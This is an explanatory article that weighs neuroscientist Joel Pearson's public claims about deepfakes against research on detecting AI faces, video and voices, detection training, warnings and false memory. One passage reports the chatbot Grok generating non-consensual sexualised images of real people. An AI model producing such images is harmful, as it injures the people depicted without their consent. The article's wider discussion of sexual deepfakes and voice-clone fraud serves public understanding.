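# Joel Pearson on deepfakes, synthetic media and the psychology of trust

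## Who Joel Pearson is and what he has said about deepfakes

Joel Pearson is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He built his reputation on laboratory studies of intuition and mental imagery, the pictures people form in their minds. Since the release of ChatGPT, he has talked in public mainly about what artificial intelligence may do to people's psychology. Deepfakes come up regularly in those talks, usually for a few minutes at a time. He makes three claims about them: people can no longer reliably tell AI-generated images, video and voices from real ones; a fake goes on affecting the people who saw it even after they learn it is fake; and the quantity of fakes is weakening trust in what people see online.

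Synthetic media means images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, a picture of an apple that an image generator makes for someone who cannot form mental pictures is synthetic media, though it misleads nobody. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person, real or invented, convincingly enough to pass as a genuine recording. The American radio programme Science Friday reported that fake AI images of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in custody circulated online after US forces captured him. Definitions of deepfakes vary, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* (2026) includes text but limits the term to people who appear to say or do things they never did, which excludes invented faces.

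### From mental imagery to AI

Pearson grew up in the Blue Mountains west of Sydney and enrolled in architecture after school. He then moved through science, fine arts and filmmaking before returning to science because of an obsession with consciousness, according to Money magazine's *He spent 20 years studying the mind then AI changed everything*. He founded and still directs the Future Minds Lab at UNSW. The lab specialises in finding objective measures for experiences that many scientists considered too subjective to study.

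Mental imagery is hard to measure. Most researchers use the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, in which people rate how vivid their own mental pictures are. In an interview with the podcast host Ross Dawson, *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition* (2025), Pearson objected that the rating mixes up the image with the person's judgement of it. Two people could picture the same sunset, and one might rate it 4 and the other 1. His lab has spent well over a decade developing measures that avoid this problem. Pearson treats intuition as a learned use of unconscious information, and his lab also found a way to produce it in volunteers and check whether it improved their decisions, confidence and reaction times. His book *The Intuition Toolkit* (2024) offers five rules for when to trust intuition.

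This background is only partly relevant to deepfakes. Pearson's study of mental imagery gives him good reason to ask how a vivid false video affects the images people later recall, but face recognition, misinformation and the detection of forged video are separate fields with their own specialists.

Pearson turned to AI after ChatGPT was released. He told Money magazine that he had expected a well-known psychologist, such as the American Adam Grant, to explain its social and psychological effects. Journalists instead went to computer scientists, who in his view know AI thoroughly but know little about schools or human behaviour. So he took up the subject himself and coined the title "neurofuturist". In *Human vs Machine*, a UNSW Centre for Ideas talk and discussion at his university, he explained the idea by asking whether someone ten years earlier could have predicted social media's effect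 on young people by pulling together everything known about the mind and brain. Neurofuturism is the attempt to make that kind of prediction about AI.

UNSW now calls him the world's first neurofuturist, a title he made up. He is also Deputy Director of Human Readiness at the university's AI Institute, and his university profile lists Google, KPMG and Pixar among the companies that have hired him to prepare their leaders for AI. He therefore has a professional interest in the message that organisations neglect the human side of the technology.

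### What he has said, and when

Deepfakes came up on at least five public occasions between April 2024 and June 2026, though on one of them only the presenter raised the subject.

- 20 April 2024: in ABC's *Scarier than killer robots* (2024), an episode of the Australian public broadcaster's psychology programme *All in the Mind*, he warned that deepfakes enter long-term memory and keep their effect after people learn the truth.
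- 4 September 2025: on a panel with the technology journalist Karen Hao, which UNSW's *Karen Hao* (2025) records, he gave this lasting effect its technical name, the "continued influence effect", and said that he no longer believes what he sees online.
- 2 December 2025: on the podcast *Humans + AI* he told Dawson that watching clips of himself made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had caused him for a moment to doubt his own memory.
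- 7 March 2026: in a second *All in the Mind* interview, ABC's *Is AI making our brains lazier?* (2026), the presenter Sana Qadar recalled their earlier conversation about deepfakes, and Pearson did not take the subject up.
- 2 June 2026: at UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Human vs Machine* (2026) he played two videos of himself, both of them AI-generated, and told the audience that "seeing is no longer believing".

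His language grew more sweeping over those two years. In 2024 he said that deepfakes can look real and that software can produce them in real time. In June 2026 he told an audience that anyone can make a deepfake video from a single photograph or join a video call as somebody else, and that seeing is "absolutely" no longer believing. The tools improved a great deal in between, which may explain the stronger wording.

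Pearson supports regulating deepfakes but has given little detail. At the 2025 panel, the chair, computer scientist Toby Walsh, asked whether governments should regulate against deepfakes, and Pearson answered "Yes." When Walsh suggested that they would corrupt politics, Pearson replied that he thought they already had, to some degree. The conversation then moved on to relationships between people and chatbots, and Pearson did not say what a law should prohibit or whom it should apply to.

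### Sexual deepfakes

Pearson spoke about sexual deepfakes in the 2024 interview. ABC's written version, *Artificial intelligence has psychological impacts our brains might not be ready for*, mixes his words with the reporter's, so it takes some care to tell who said what.

Pearson himself gives the best-known number when he says, "I think 96 per cent of deepfakes so far have been non-consensual pornography." The article gives no source for it. The figure very likely comes from a 2019 count by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, which found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. If so, it was more than four years old when Pearson used it. Deeptrace's count also excluded still images, including those that undressing apps produce.

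The figure is close to useless as a guide to 2026. Sora 2 and similar programs let anyone make a clip of a person doing something ordinary, such as playing in an orchestra, so the pornographic share of all deepfakes has probably fallen, though the number of sexual deepfakes may well have risen. People no longer need a specialised undressing app to make them. Early in 2026, Science Friday discussed the news that Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, was generating images of real people in transparent bikinis without their consent.

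The 2024 interview took place a few months after sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online. ABC reported that one image drew 47 million views before the platform suspended the account. Pearson talked about the people who saw the pictures. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that devoted fans might forget them, but "people who know less of her will be a lot more vulnerable", because they have a less developed mental model of her for the fake to compete with. The article doesn't quote him on the effect on Swift.

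When discussing teenagers, Pearson turned to the effect on the person in the picture. The reporter introduced the example of "nudifying" apps, which use AI to undress a fully clothed person in a photograph, and asked readers to imagine a school student as the target. Pearson said that, with the brain still developing, "it's going to do pretty nasty things to their mental health". He cited no study for this prediction, though he is very likely right.

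This harm differs from the ones Pearson usually talks about because it does not depend on fooling anyone. A student can suffer even when classmates know that an app made the picture. Pearson's three claims all concern what viewers believe, remember or trust. But by his own figure, the great majority of deepfakes up to 2024 were sexual images of people who had not consented, and the worst of that damage falls on the person shown. Even if research confirmed all three claims, they would leave out much of the harm deepfakes have done to people so far.

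### Deepfakes within his wider view of AI

Pearson worries more about uncertainty and change than about deepfakes. In the March 2026 interview, Qadar listed the subjects of their first conversation (job losses, pornographic deepfakes, chatbot companions) and asked what concerned him most now. He answered that "the elephant in the room has to be uncertainty and change". He argued that people become stressed and anxious when they cannot predict whether their job will exist in a few years, and that AI is about to put whole populations in that position. In the June 2026 talk, he listed trust as one of many things that AI will disrupt, along with work, companies, human relationships and eventually capitalism.

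He ranks all of these ahead of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. At UNSW Centre for Ideas he granted that extinction has a "nonzero probability" and deserves attention. But he called it a hypothesis about the future that relies on projecting human and animal traits onto machines, whereas the disruption of jobs and relationships began a year or two ago. This argument from timing is weaker than it sounds, because a harm that has already started may still deserve less attention than a much larger one that might come later. Pearson also says he speaks out because people should hear warnings before the damage is done, and those who worry about extinction say the same. The timing does count in his favour on deepfakes, since they already exist and researchers can run experiments on them.

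Pearson describes himself as an optimist. He expects "some kind of AI utopia" after a hard decade or two, with cures for diseases and progress on climate change, but says the outcome depends on how well governments and individuals prepare. The Sora 2 clips that unsettled him also made him think of a possible therapy, in which people with phobias or nervous speakers would watch realistic videos of themselves coping well. He told Dawson that he knew of nobody testing this and had been urging clinical colleagues to try.

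Pearson raises the alarm deliberately. At the end of the 2024 interview, he said he hoped that much of what he had described "won't be as catastrophic as I'm making out", and that raising the alarm now could prevent suffering later. This is reasonable for a public scientist, but it means he tends to describe the more worrying end of the range of possible outcomes, and his stronger phrases are best read with that in mind.

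Pearson offers expert commentary. He appears to have published no experiments on deepfakes, and he mentions none of his own in these interviews and talks. At the 2025 panel he said that scientists would normally win a grant, do the research and then give advice, but that AI is moving too fast for this, so he applies what is already known about the brain and behaviour to where the technology seems to be heading. How far to trust his advice depends on whether findings about older kinds of false information carry over to AI-generated video, and new experiments are needed to find out. Other researchers have begun to run them. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), for example, Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a deepfake still sways people who have read a warning that it is fake.

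His figures are looser than his general points. One evening in June 2026, he said the synthetic share of what people see on social media was probably "half or 60-70%", and later that it was probably "over half". He gave no source for either figure. Some of the strongest wording attributed to him is not his. ABC's reporter, not Pearson, wrote that fake information can have a "permanent" impact. In the quotations, Pearson says that the information "sticks with you" and that the effects "stick". The Sora 2 story is one man's account of being briefly confused, and the two-video test was a show of hands in a lecture hall.

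## Why people struggle to tell synthetic media from real recordings

In June 2026, Pearson played an audience two AI-generated videos as part of a game. He said that one showed the real Joel and the other the "synthetic AI Joel", spoke of turning up "the dials of intuition", and told the audience to look for any cues they could see. In a show of hands, some people picked the second video as the fake and others picked the first, with perhaps a few more for the first, judging by his reaction in the transcript from UNSW Centre for Ideas. He then told them that both videos were AI-generated.

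Everyone who voted against one clip had accepted the other as genuine, so each video fooled some of the audience. But the game can't show how well people detect deepfakes, because both clips were fake and the vote had no right answer. Pearson had told the audience that one video was real, so anybody who suspected both had no way to vote. Nor do we know how many people would have mistaken a genuine clip of Pearson for a synthetic one, because he didn't show any. In a proper test, researchers mix real and fake items and count both the fakes that people accept and the real recordings that they reject.

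Pearson's larger claim is that people can join a video call as somebody else, since software can now change both face and voice live. This matters more than a convincing clip because many people use a call to check whether a message is genuine. He gave no example, but criminals had used cloned voices years earlier. In University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022), the neuroscientist Thomas Carlson mentioned frauds in Dubai and the UK in which finance staff thought they heard a trusted client or associate and transferred tens of millions of dollars. Pearson has said very little about voices alone, and in the June talk he mentioned them only briefly, as part of the live disguise.

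### Faces that look more real than photographs

Pearson says people can't reliably tell real from fake, and some laboratory results are worse than that suggests. Much of the research uses still pictures of faces, and in several experiments people judged AI-generated faces real more often than photographs of real people. Researchers call this hyperrealism.

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, tested whether people could tell AI-generated faces from photographs at the University of Florida. Each participant saw 80 faces, half of them photographs and half made with StyleGAN2, NVIDIA's face generator. They saw each face for three seconds, then had three more seconds to rate it from certainly fake to certainly real. The analysis covered 147 people in two age groups, 18 to 37 and 60 to 89. Both groups rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, and the difference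 was larger in the older group. "You're actually worse than just guessing," said Natalie Ebner, who led the research, in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

The study's design may have pushed the result in that direction. The team drew its photographs at random from a large database but chose the fakes by hand, rejecting any with obvious flaws, so participants compared the better fakes with unselected photographs. A scammer would choose a profile picture the same way, which makes the comparison a fair guide to fraud but a less fair one to the generator's average output.

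The most likely explanation for hyperrealism is that AI faces are too typical. Macdonald (2026) explains in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that a generator builds each face from patterns that recur across a huge set of photographs, so its faces drift towards the average. Psychologists at the Australian National University (ANU) found that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than human ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Dawel, Mah and colleagues write in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that people can judge these qualities accurately but often draw the wrong conclusion, taking a slightly odd face for a fake when real faces are more likely to look odd.

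The effect does not extend to every face. In an experiment described in the University of Aberdeen's *Every day, we see people online* (2025), people labelled about two in three White AI faces as human. With Asian and Black faces, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers think this is because developers train these systems mostly on White faces.

In other recent experiments, people scored close to chance rather than below it. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that James Dunn of UNSW, Pearson's own university, worked with ANU researchers to test 125 people on spotting AI-generated faces. They included 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The super-recognisers did only a little better than everyone else, scoring 57.3 per cent compared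 with 50.7 per cent, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Most of these results come from tests of images made with StyleGAN, which NVIDIA released in three versions between 2019 and 2021. All three are old by the standards of late 2026. Anyone can still use them to make a fake profile picture, but people now make most synthetic images with newer, general-purpose programs that work differently. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, from October 2025, reports that result for pictures that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E made of faces viewers already knew. The researchers barred participants from using mobile phones so that everyone saw the pictures at a decent size. People scrolling on a phone would probably do no better.

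Pearson's claim is probably truer of current tools than of those tested in most of these experiments, because better generators leave fewer flaws to notice. It is less clear that people will keep erring in the same direction. Newer programs may not produce average-looking faces as StyleGAN does, so hyperrealism could shrink even as detection gets harder.

### Video and voices

Pearson's clips included movement and speech, which give viewers more to go on than a still face. Washburn and colleagues note that people find fake stills particularly hard to spot compared with fake video, but people struggle with fake video too. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes FakeET, an experiment in which researchers tracked people's eyes as they watched real and manipulated footage. Viewers judged the real videos most accurately, did worse on the easier deepfakes and did worst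 on the difficult ones. When they watched deepfakes, their gaze concentrated around the altered parts of the face, so looking in the wrong place doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

FakeET predates Sora 2 by several years, and its deepfakes altered faces in existing footage. A fully generated clip has no join between real and fake parts, so the experiment probably understates how hard detection is now. The review also covers eight other studies of how people process synthetic pictures and video, and found no pattern of eye movements that reliably identifies AI content. The strongest pattern across the studies was that detection became harder as visible flaws disappeared.

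Listeners seem to do about as badly with voices. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a 2025 paper on AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found that people readily took unlabelled, trained AI voices for human. This suggests hyperrealism may extend to sound, although earlier research had found that listeners rated AI and human voices as equally real. The researchers suspect that a calm script makes a synthetic voice more convincing. A soothing meditation is very different from a phone call from a frightened relative, so this is only indirect evidence about fraud. Age may also matter, as Washburn and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones detecting fake audio.

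### Whether gut feeling can pick out a fake

When Pearson asked his audience to use their intuition, he raised a question that his own research bears on. Because he treats intuition as learned, nobody is born with it, and it counts as intuition only if it leads to better decisions or actions. A chess player develops it by seeing many positions and how they turned out, and can then sense a good move before being able to explain it. In *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition* he spells out his five rules, whose initials form the acronym SMILE:

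- Self-awareness: don't use intuition when highly emotional, whether the emotion is good or bad. Intuition shows up as faint sensations in the gut, chest or palms, and strong feelings flood them.
- Mastery: use it only where the brain has had time to learn which cues go with good and bad outcomes.
- Instincts and addictions: don't mistake a craving, for a drug or for social media, for an intuition.
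- Low probability: don't use it for rare events or for any judgement about odds. Simply thinking about sharks while swimming causes fear, however rare sharks are.
- Environment: be careful in a new setting, because the brain ties what it learns to the place where it learned it.

A University of Sydney experiment gave some support to the idea that people might sense a fake without knowing it. In *Are you for real?*, Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used fake images made with the first version of StyleGAN. They showed 200 people recruited online 25 real and 25 fake faces, each for a fifth of a second, and asked which were which. They then used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals at the scalp, to record the brain activity of 22 students. The students watched rapid streams of pictures and pressed a button whenever a small circle turned red. The researchers didn't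 tell them until afterwards that half the images were fake.

The University of Sydney announced that brain activity identified the deepfakes 54 per cent of the time, while people asked outright identified 37 per cent. The 54 per cent is the score of a computer program that researchers trained on EEG recordings of students viewing most of the faces. The program then used recordings for the remaining faces to guess whether each was real. Guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent. The result was statistically reliable, so the signals contained some trace of the difference between real and fake faces. That trace could come from a simple difference in texture, and the score doesn't show that the students felt any suspicion. The two scores also come from different people doing different tasks, so the experiment did not show that anyone's brain activity distinguished a fake that the same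 person missed.

Participants scored 37 per cent, but people who cannot see any difference should score about 50. Moshel and colleagues found that participants tended to swap the labels, calling real faces fake and fake faces real. If 37 per cent is the score across all fifty faces, reversing every answer would have produced 63, well above what the program extracted from the EEG. In that case, people's answers did reflect the difference between real and fake faces, but they had learned to attach the wrong label to it. The headline claim that people's brains detect deepfakes better than their answers do therefore doesn't hold up.

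Later brain studies fit this reading. For *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) recorded brain responses from people who did not know that any of the faces were artificial. According to University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces*, the AI faces seemed more familiar and more attractive, and they produced stronger activity in networks that deal with emotional evaluation and recognition memory. The university presents this as the brain recognising what the eye misses, but familiarity and liking would make a person less suspicious. In Florida, Washburn and colleagues scanned 126 of their participants and found that the anterior insula, a region that helps to flag untrustworthy faces, was less active for deepfakes than for photographs, and less active the more real a face seemed. The scans can't show whether the lower activity caused the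 mistake or merely accompanied it, but either way an untrained gut feeling about one of these faces is likely to be reassuring.

Pearson's mastery rule may explain this difficulty. If intuition comes from learning which cues go with which outcomes, viewers who never find out which clips were fake have nothing to learn from. Everyday experience may be worse than no feedback, because people hear about clumsy fakes but rarely about the good ones they accepted. They come to believe that fakes have strange teeth or six fingers, and that they are good at spotting them. UNSW's announcement of the Dunn experiment, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), describes the same combination of outdated visual cues and misplaced confidence.

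If the rule holds, people should also improve once they are told the answers. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 people at ANU. Participants rated about 100 faces on six qualities (distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness). The researchers told them which faces were AI but not how the qualities differed between AI and real faces, so participants had to work that out themselves. Before and after the training, they were tested on new faces, picking the one AI face out of three. Average accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Everyone improved, and a few came close to perfect. A Canadian team got equally strong results, and the training also worked online.

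This is good support for Pearson's rule. People who simply took the test twice showed no such gain, so seeing more faces without the answers was not enough. Before training, people's strong hunches were no more likely to be right than their weak ones, but afterward their confidence matched how often they were right. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the rating exercise, since the people who only repeated the test got neither. Testing a second group that rated the same hundred faces without labels would settle that. Participants who consciously score a face for symmetry may also be using something more deliberate than intuition in Pearson's sense.

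A briefer kind of training did much less. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, published in November 2025, researchers pointed out typical rendering errors and gave people feedback on a short run of faces. The training took about five minutes, with feedback on ten faces, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The experiments involved 664 people and used StyleGAN3, the generator behind the ANU training too, as University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports. These are the results when people judged one face at a time:

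| Group | Fake faces called fake | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ability, untrained | 31% | 46% |
| Typical ability, trained | 51% | 49% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 39% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% |

News coverage focused on the first column, where training produced a large improvement. But after training, people of typical ability called real faces fake almost as often as they called fake faces fake. They had lost their bias towards the AI faces but gained almost no discernment, the ability to believe genuine material and reject fake material. Only the super-recognisers could really tell the two apart.

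The ANU method looks better, perhaps because it gave people ten times as many labelled faces and pointed them to the whole face instead of to errors that the next software update may remove. The task was also easier because participants knew that exactly one face in three was fake, which nobody knows when looking at a dating profile. Amy Dawel, the lead researcher, says in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that her team still has to find out whether the skill carries over to other generators and how to make it last. Pearson's account gives some reason to doubt that it carries over, since an intuition learned from StyleGAN3 faces may fail or even mislead people when the faces come from somewhere else.

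### A relative's voice asking for money

The following example applies Pearson's five rules to fraud, which he does not do in the interview where he sets them out, and he might not agree with all of it. Suppose a woman gets a call from an unfamiliar number and hears her daughter crying. She is told that there has been an accident and that her daughter needs several thousand dollars within half an hour.

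Under Pearson's first rule, a mother who hears a scammer's clone of her daughter's voice shouldn't trust her gut, because she is terrified. He advises waiting until the body calms down, which the scammer's deadline is meant to prevent. Her twenty years of listening to her daughter don't give her the mastery she needs either. They have taught her to recognise her daughter's voice, and a good clone will trigger that recognition. Like almost all parents, she has had no practice at telling her child's voice from a copy.

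Pearson mainly uses the rule on instincts to warn about cravings, so it needs some stretching to fit this case. The urge to protect a child is at least as strong as a craving, and it is no guide to who is calling. Probability is no easier to judge by feel. A real accident and a cloned voice are both rare, and the woman would have to compare their likelihoods while picturing a wrecked car. As for environment, she knows her daughter's voice from home and from ordinary calls. Her real daughter would also sound different if she were sobbing on a bad line from a strange number, so the woman could easily explain away any flaw in the clone.

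Under all five rules, therefore, the woman should not act on her feeling that the caller is her daughter. Pearson did tell Dawson that people should lean more on intuition when a decision has to be made in 15 or 20 minutes. But he was talking about an executive whose intuition conflicts with an AI's recommendation, and he wanted the executive to check the five rules first. The woman's feeling fails that check, so the deadline gives her no reason to trust it.

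She can hang up and ring her daughter's usual number. Asking the caller to switch to video would not prove who is calling if Pearson is right about live face replacement. Her intuition still has some use, because wrongly doubting her daughter would waste only a minute, while wrongly trusting a fake could lose her money. If something about the voice bothers her, that is reason enough to ring back. If she feels certain that it is her daughter, she should still ring back before she sends any money.

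## How a fake can stay in memory after it is exposed

A mother who rings her daughter's usual number and finds her safe knows that the sobbing voice was a fake. Pearson's 2024 argument is about what happens to people after they find out. It contains four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- A fake goes on affecting people after someone corrects it.
- Video does this more than other media, because it engages more senses and stirs emotion.
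- People who know little about the person shown are easier to influence, because they have a thinner mental model of that person.
- Deepfakes enter long-term memory, and people then confuse them with real events.

Pearson gave no duration for any of this, and the word "permanent" is the ABC reporter's.

### Being swayed by a fake and misremembering it

Psychologists distinguish the continued influence effect from false memory, and a person can have either without the other. The continued influence effect occurs when false information still affects a person's judgment after they learn that it is false. A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or happened differently. Suppose a man watches a fake video of his mayor admitting to a bribe, then reads that it is fake. If he remembers all of this correctly but trusts the mayor less than before, that is continued influence. He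 has a false memory if he later recalls seeing the mayor confess on the evening news.

False memories often come from a mistake in source monitoring, the mental process of working out whether a memory came from an event, a film, a dream or a video. The brain does not label memories of real events as real. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Longreads, draws on the psychologist Marcia Johnson to explain that people judge where a memory came from by qualities such as its vividness and how clearly they can picture the surroundings. Real events usually leave richer memories than imagined ones, but not always, so people sometimes guess wrong.

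A small change in wording can cause such a mistake. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) describes a classic experiment in which people watched a recording of a car accident. Researchers asked some how fast a car was going when it "hit" another, and asked others how fast it was going when it "smashed" into another. People who heard "smashed" gave higher speeds, and more of them remembered broken glass, though there was none.

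### Whether a warning removes the effect

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, published in Communications Psychology in January 2026. In two, participants watched John Carter, a fictional local official apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. In the other, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated the person's guilt and explained the rating. For comparison, some people watched a version of the bribery video in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

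The table gives the share of people who thought the person guilty because of what they saw in the video.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession covered by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first experiment | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, second experiment | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Eating meat | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

The warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake. Between 45 and 54 per cent of them still relied on the video to find the person guilty.

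Pearson's claim is about people who learn the truth after seeing a fake, whereas these participants read the warning first. Discounting the confession should have been easier for them, since they could do it as they watched, so the result counts in favour of his claim. A bigger problem is that John Carter is fictional, so participants who read about him and watched him confess may have taken the question to be whether he was guilty in the story. Their written explanations gave no sign of this, but Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule it out.

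The second bribery experiment also included a general reminder that deepfakes exist. This reminder lowered ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, yet it made people no more likely to think that this video was fake. When people saw a genuine video, the specific warning still cut the share who found Carter guilty from 90 to 66 per cent. Part of a warning's effect, then, is to make people doubt video in general, including real video.

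Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in two larger experiments, with 1,250 people in each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Even viewers who had read a warning rated the politician as more guilty than people who saw no video. In one experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The video had about half as much effect on viewers who read the warning and heard about the convictions as on viewers who had no warning and heard that the witness was a doctor.

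Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to a gap in people's understanding of the event. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who was driving the car, and people would rather keep a bad answer than have none. This is plausible, but part of the effect may be reasonable. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", and participants had no other suspect. A careful person might give the accusation a small chance of being true and rate the politician's guilt slightly higher than someone who had never heard the accusation would.

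Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues used real politicians to avoid the problem of fictional people. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), they questioned more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma attacked immigrants. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. Some viewers read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. It made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*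 (2026).

This is the closest match to what Pearson described, because the correction came after the fake. But the damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, so it was far from "permanent". The team collected its data in 2021, using voice actors and videos with small visible glitches. A more convincing fake, or one that people see repeatedly, might do longer-lasting damage. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they found it no more believable.

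Fact-checks sometimes work. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people with fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, and found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. They may have worked better here because the fakes were more believable. Few people believed that Pelosi sided with the rioters, so there was little false belief to correct, whereas a bribery scandal is easier to believe.

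An earlier experiment suggests why damaging fakes may be hard to dismiss. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 people photographs of smiling, neutral and angry faces, each after the word "REAL" or "FAKE". All the photographs were real. Participants rated smiles labelled fake as less positive and took longer to judge them. EEG recordings showed that early brain responses to these smiles no longer differed from responses to neutral faces. Angry faces had their usual effect under either label. The study was small, used still faces and did not test memory. If the pattern holds more widely, learning that a video is fake would reduce the influence of flattering videos more than that of damaging ones.

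### Video compared with text and photographs

Text is surprisingly good at creating false memories, though Pearson's reason for singling out video is sensible. Murphy and colleagues asked 436 people about remakes of well-known films, some real and others invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each film and, for half the films, also watched a clip. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes. On average, 49 per cent of people remembered an invented film. Adding the deepfake made no reliable difference. The Will Smith film was remembered by 39 per cent after the clip and 45 per cent after the text alone, and an invented *Captain Marvel* remake by 75 per cent after the clip and 70 per cent after the text alone.

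The 49 per cent figure uses a broad definition of memory. Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, seen clips of it or merely heard of it. Someone who vaguely thinks they have heard of a remake has made a much smaller mistake than someone who remembers watching it. The researchers then told participants that some of the films might be invented and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each one was to be real. The invented films scored about 30 on average and the real ones 66, so a simple hint restored much of people's ability to tell them apart.

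An experiment from the MIT Media Lab seems to point the other way. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, which appeared at the CHI computing conference in 2025, worked with Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for research on false memory. They showed 200 people 24 photographs and had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Participants then saw a second set of pictures and answered questions about the originals. The team had used AI to edit half the pictures for some groups, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Each group of 50 saw a different second set, and these are the shares of false memories:

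- the original photographs again: 18.9 per cent
- AI-generated videos of the original photographs: 23.7 per cent
- AI-edited photographs: 31.4 per cent
- AI-generated videos of the edited photographs: 38.7 per cent

Edited videos therefore produced about twice as many false memories as the original photographs. Most of that increase came from the editing. Turning edited photographs into video added about seven percentage points, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't list this difference among the statistically significant ones for false memories. Every group saw an "AI-enhanced" label and false memories still occurred, but without an unlabelled group the experiment can't show whether the label reduced them. The experiment also had no group that read a false description instead of seeing a picture.

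The two studies don't really conflict, because they compared different things. Murphy and colleagues compared video with text and found no difference, while the MIT team compared moving pictures with still ones and found at most a modest difference. Text may work as well as video because readers have to imagine the scene, and imagining an event can create a memory of it. In an older experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, 80 per cent of people who read a false story about a childhood balloon ride formed a false memory of it, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw a doctored photograph.

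Some newer results support Pearson. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Murphy's team later asked an undergraduate with no special training to make deepfakes of well-known Irish politicians. Only 6 per cent of participants remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent after a better one made with a paid service. The effect on votes was less consistent. Audio alone put people off voting for Simon Harris more than the paid-service deepfake did, and no version affected the vote for Mary Lou McDonald. Dan found that fake scandal videos damaged reputations while text-only fakes did not. But *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, found that people believed deepfakes about as readily as false text or audio.

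*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found the evidence inconclusive. Many of the studies did not compare the deepfake with a text version. Pearson may well be right about very good fakes, since the best Irish deepfake produced the most false memories, but the evidence does not support a general claim that video stays in memory better than text.

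### How much the viewer already knows

In 2021, Hughes, Fried and colleagues reported the best-known early experiments on deepfakes and attitudes, seven studies with 2,558 people, in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions*. Participants watched or listened to a man called Chris say very nice or very nasty things about himself. Deepfakes changed what people said they thought of him 91 per cent as much as genuine recordings did, and people who recognised the fake were swayed about as much as everyone else. None of the participants already knew Chris, so the studies can't test Pearson's point that Taylor Swift's devoted fans would be less vulnerable than other people.

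The experiments on warnings have the same limitation, since John Carter, Amelia Palmer and the politician in the hit-and-run story were all fictional. Hameleers's team used real politicians, and Petrova reports that the damage was greatest among their supporters. Supporters probably know more about a politician than other people do, which seems to count against Pearson, but they also start with a higher opinion. Opponents already thought so badly of Pelosi that a fake could hardly lower their opinion further. A supporter may also know little about a politician's record, so support is a poor measure of the mental model Pearson had in mind.

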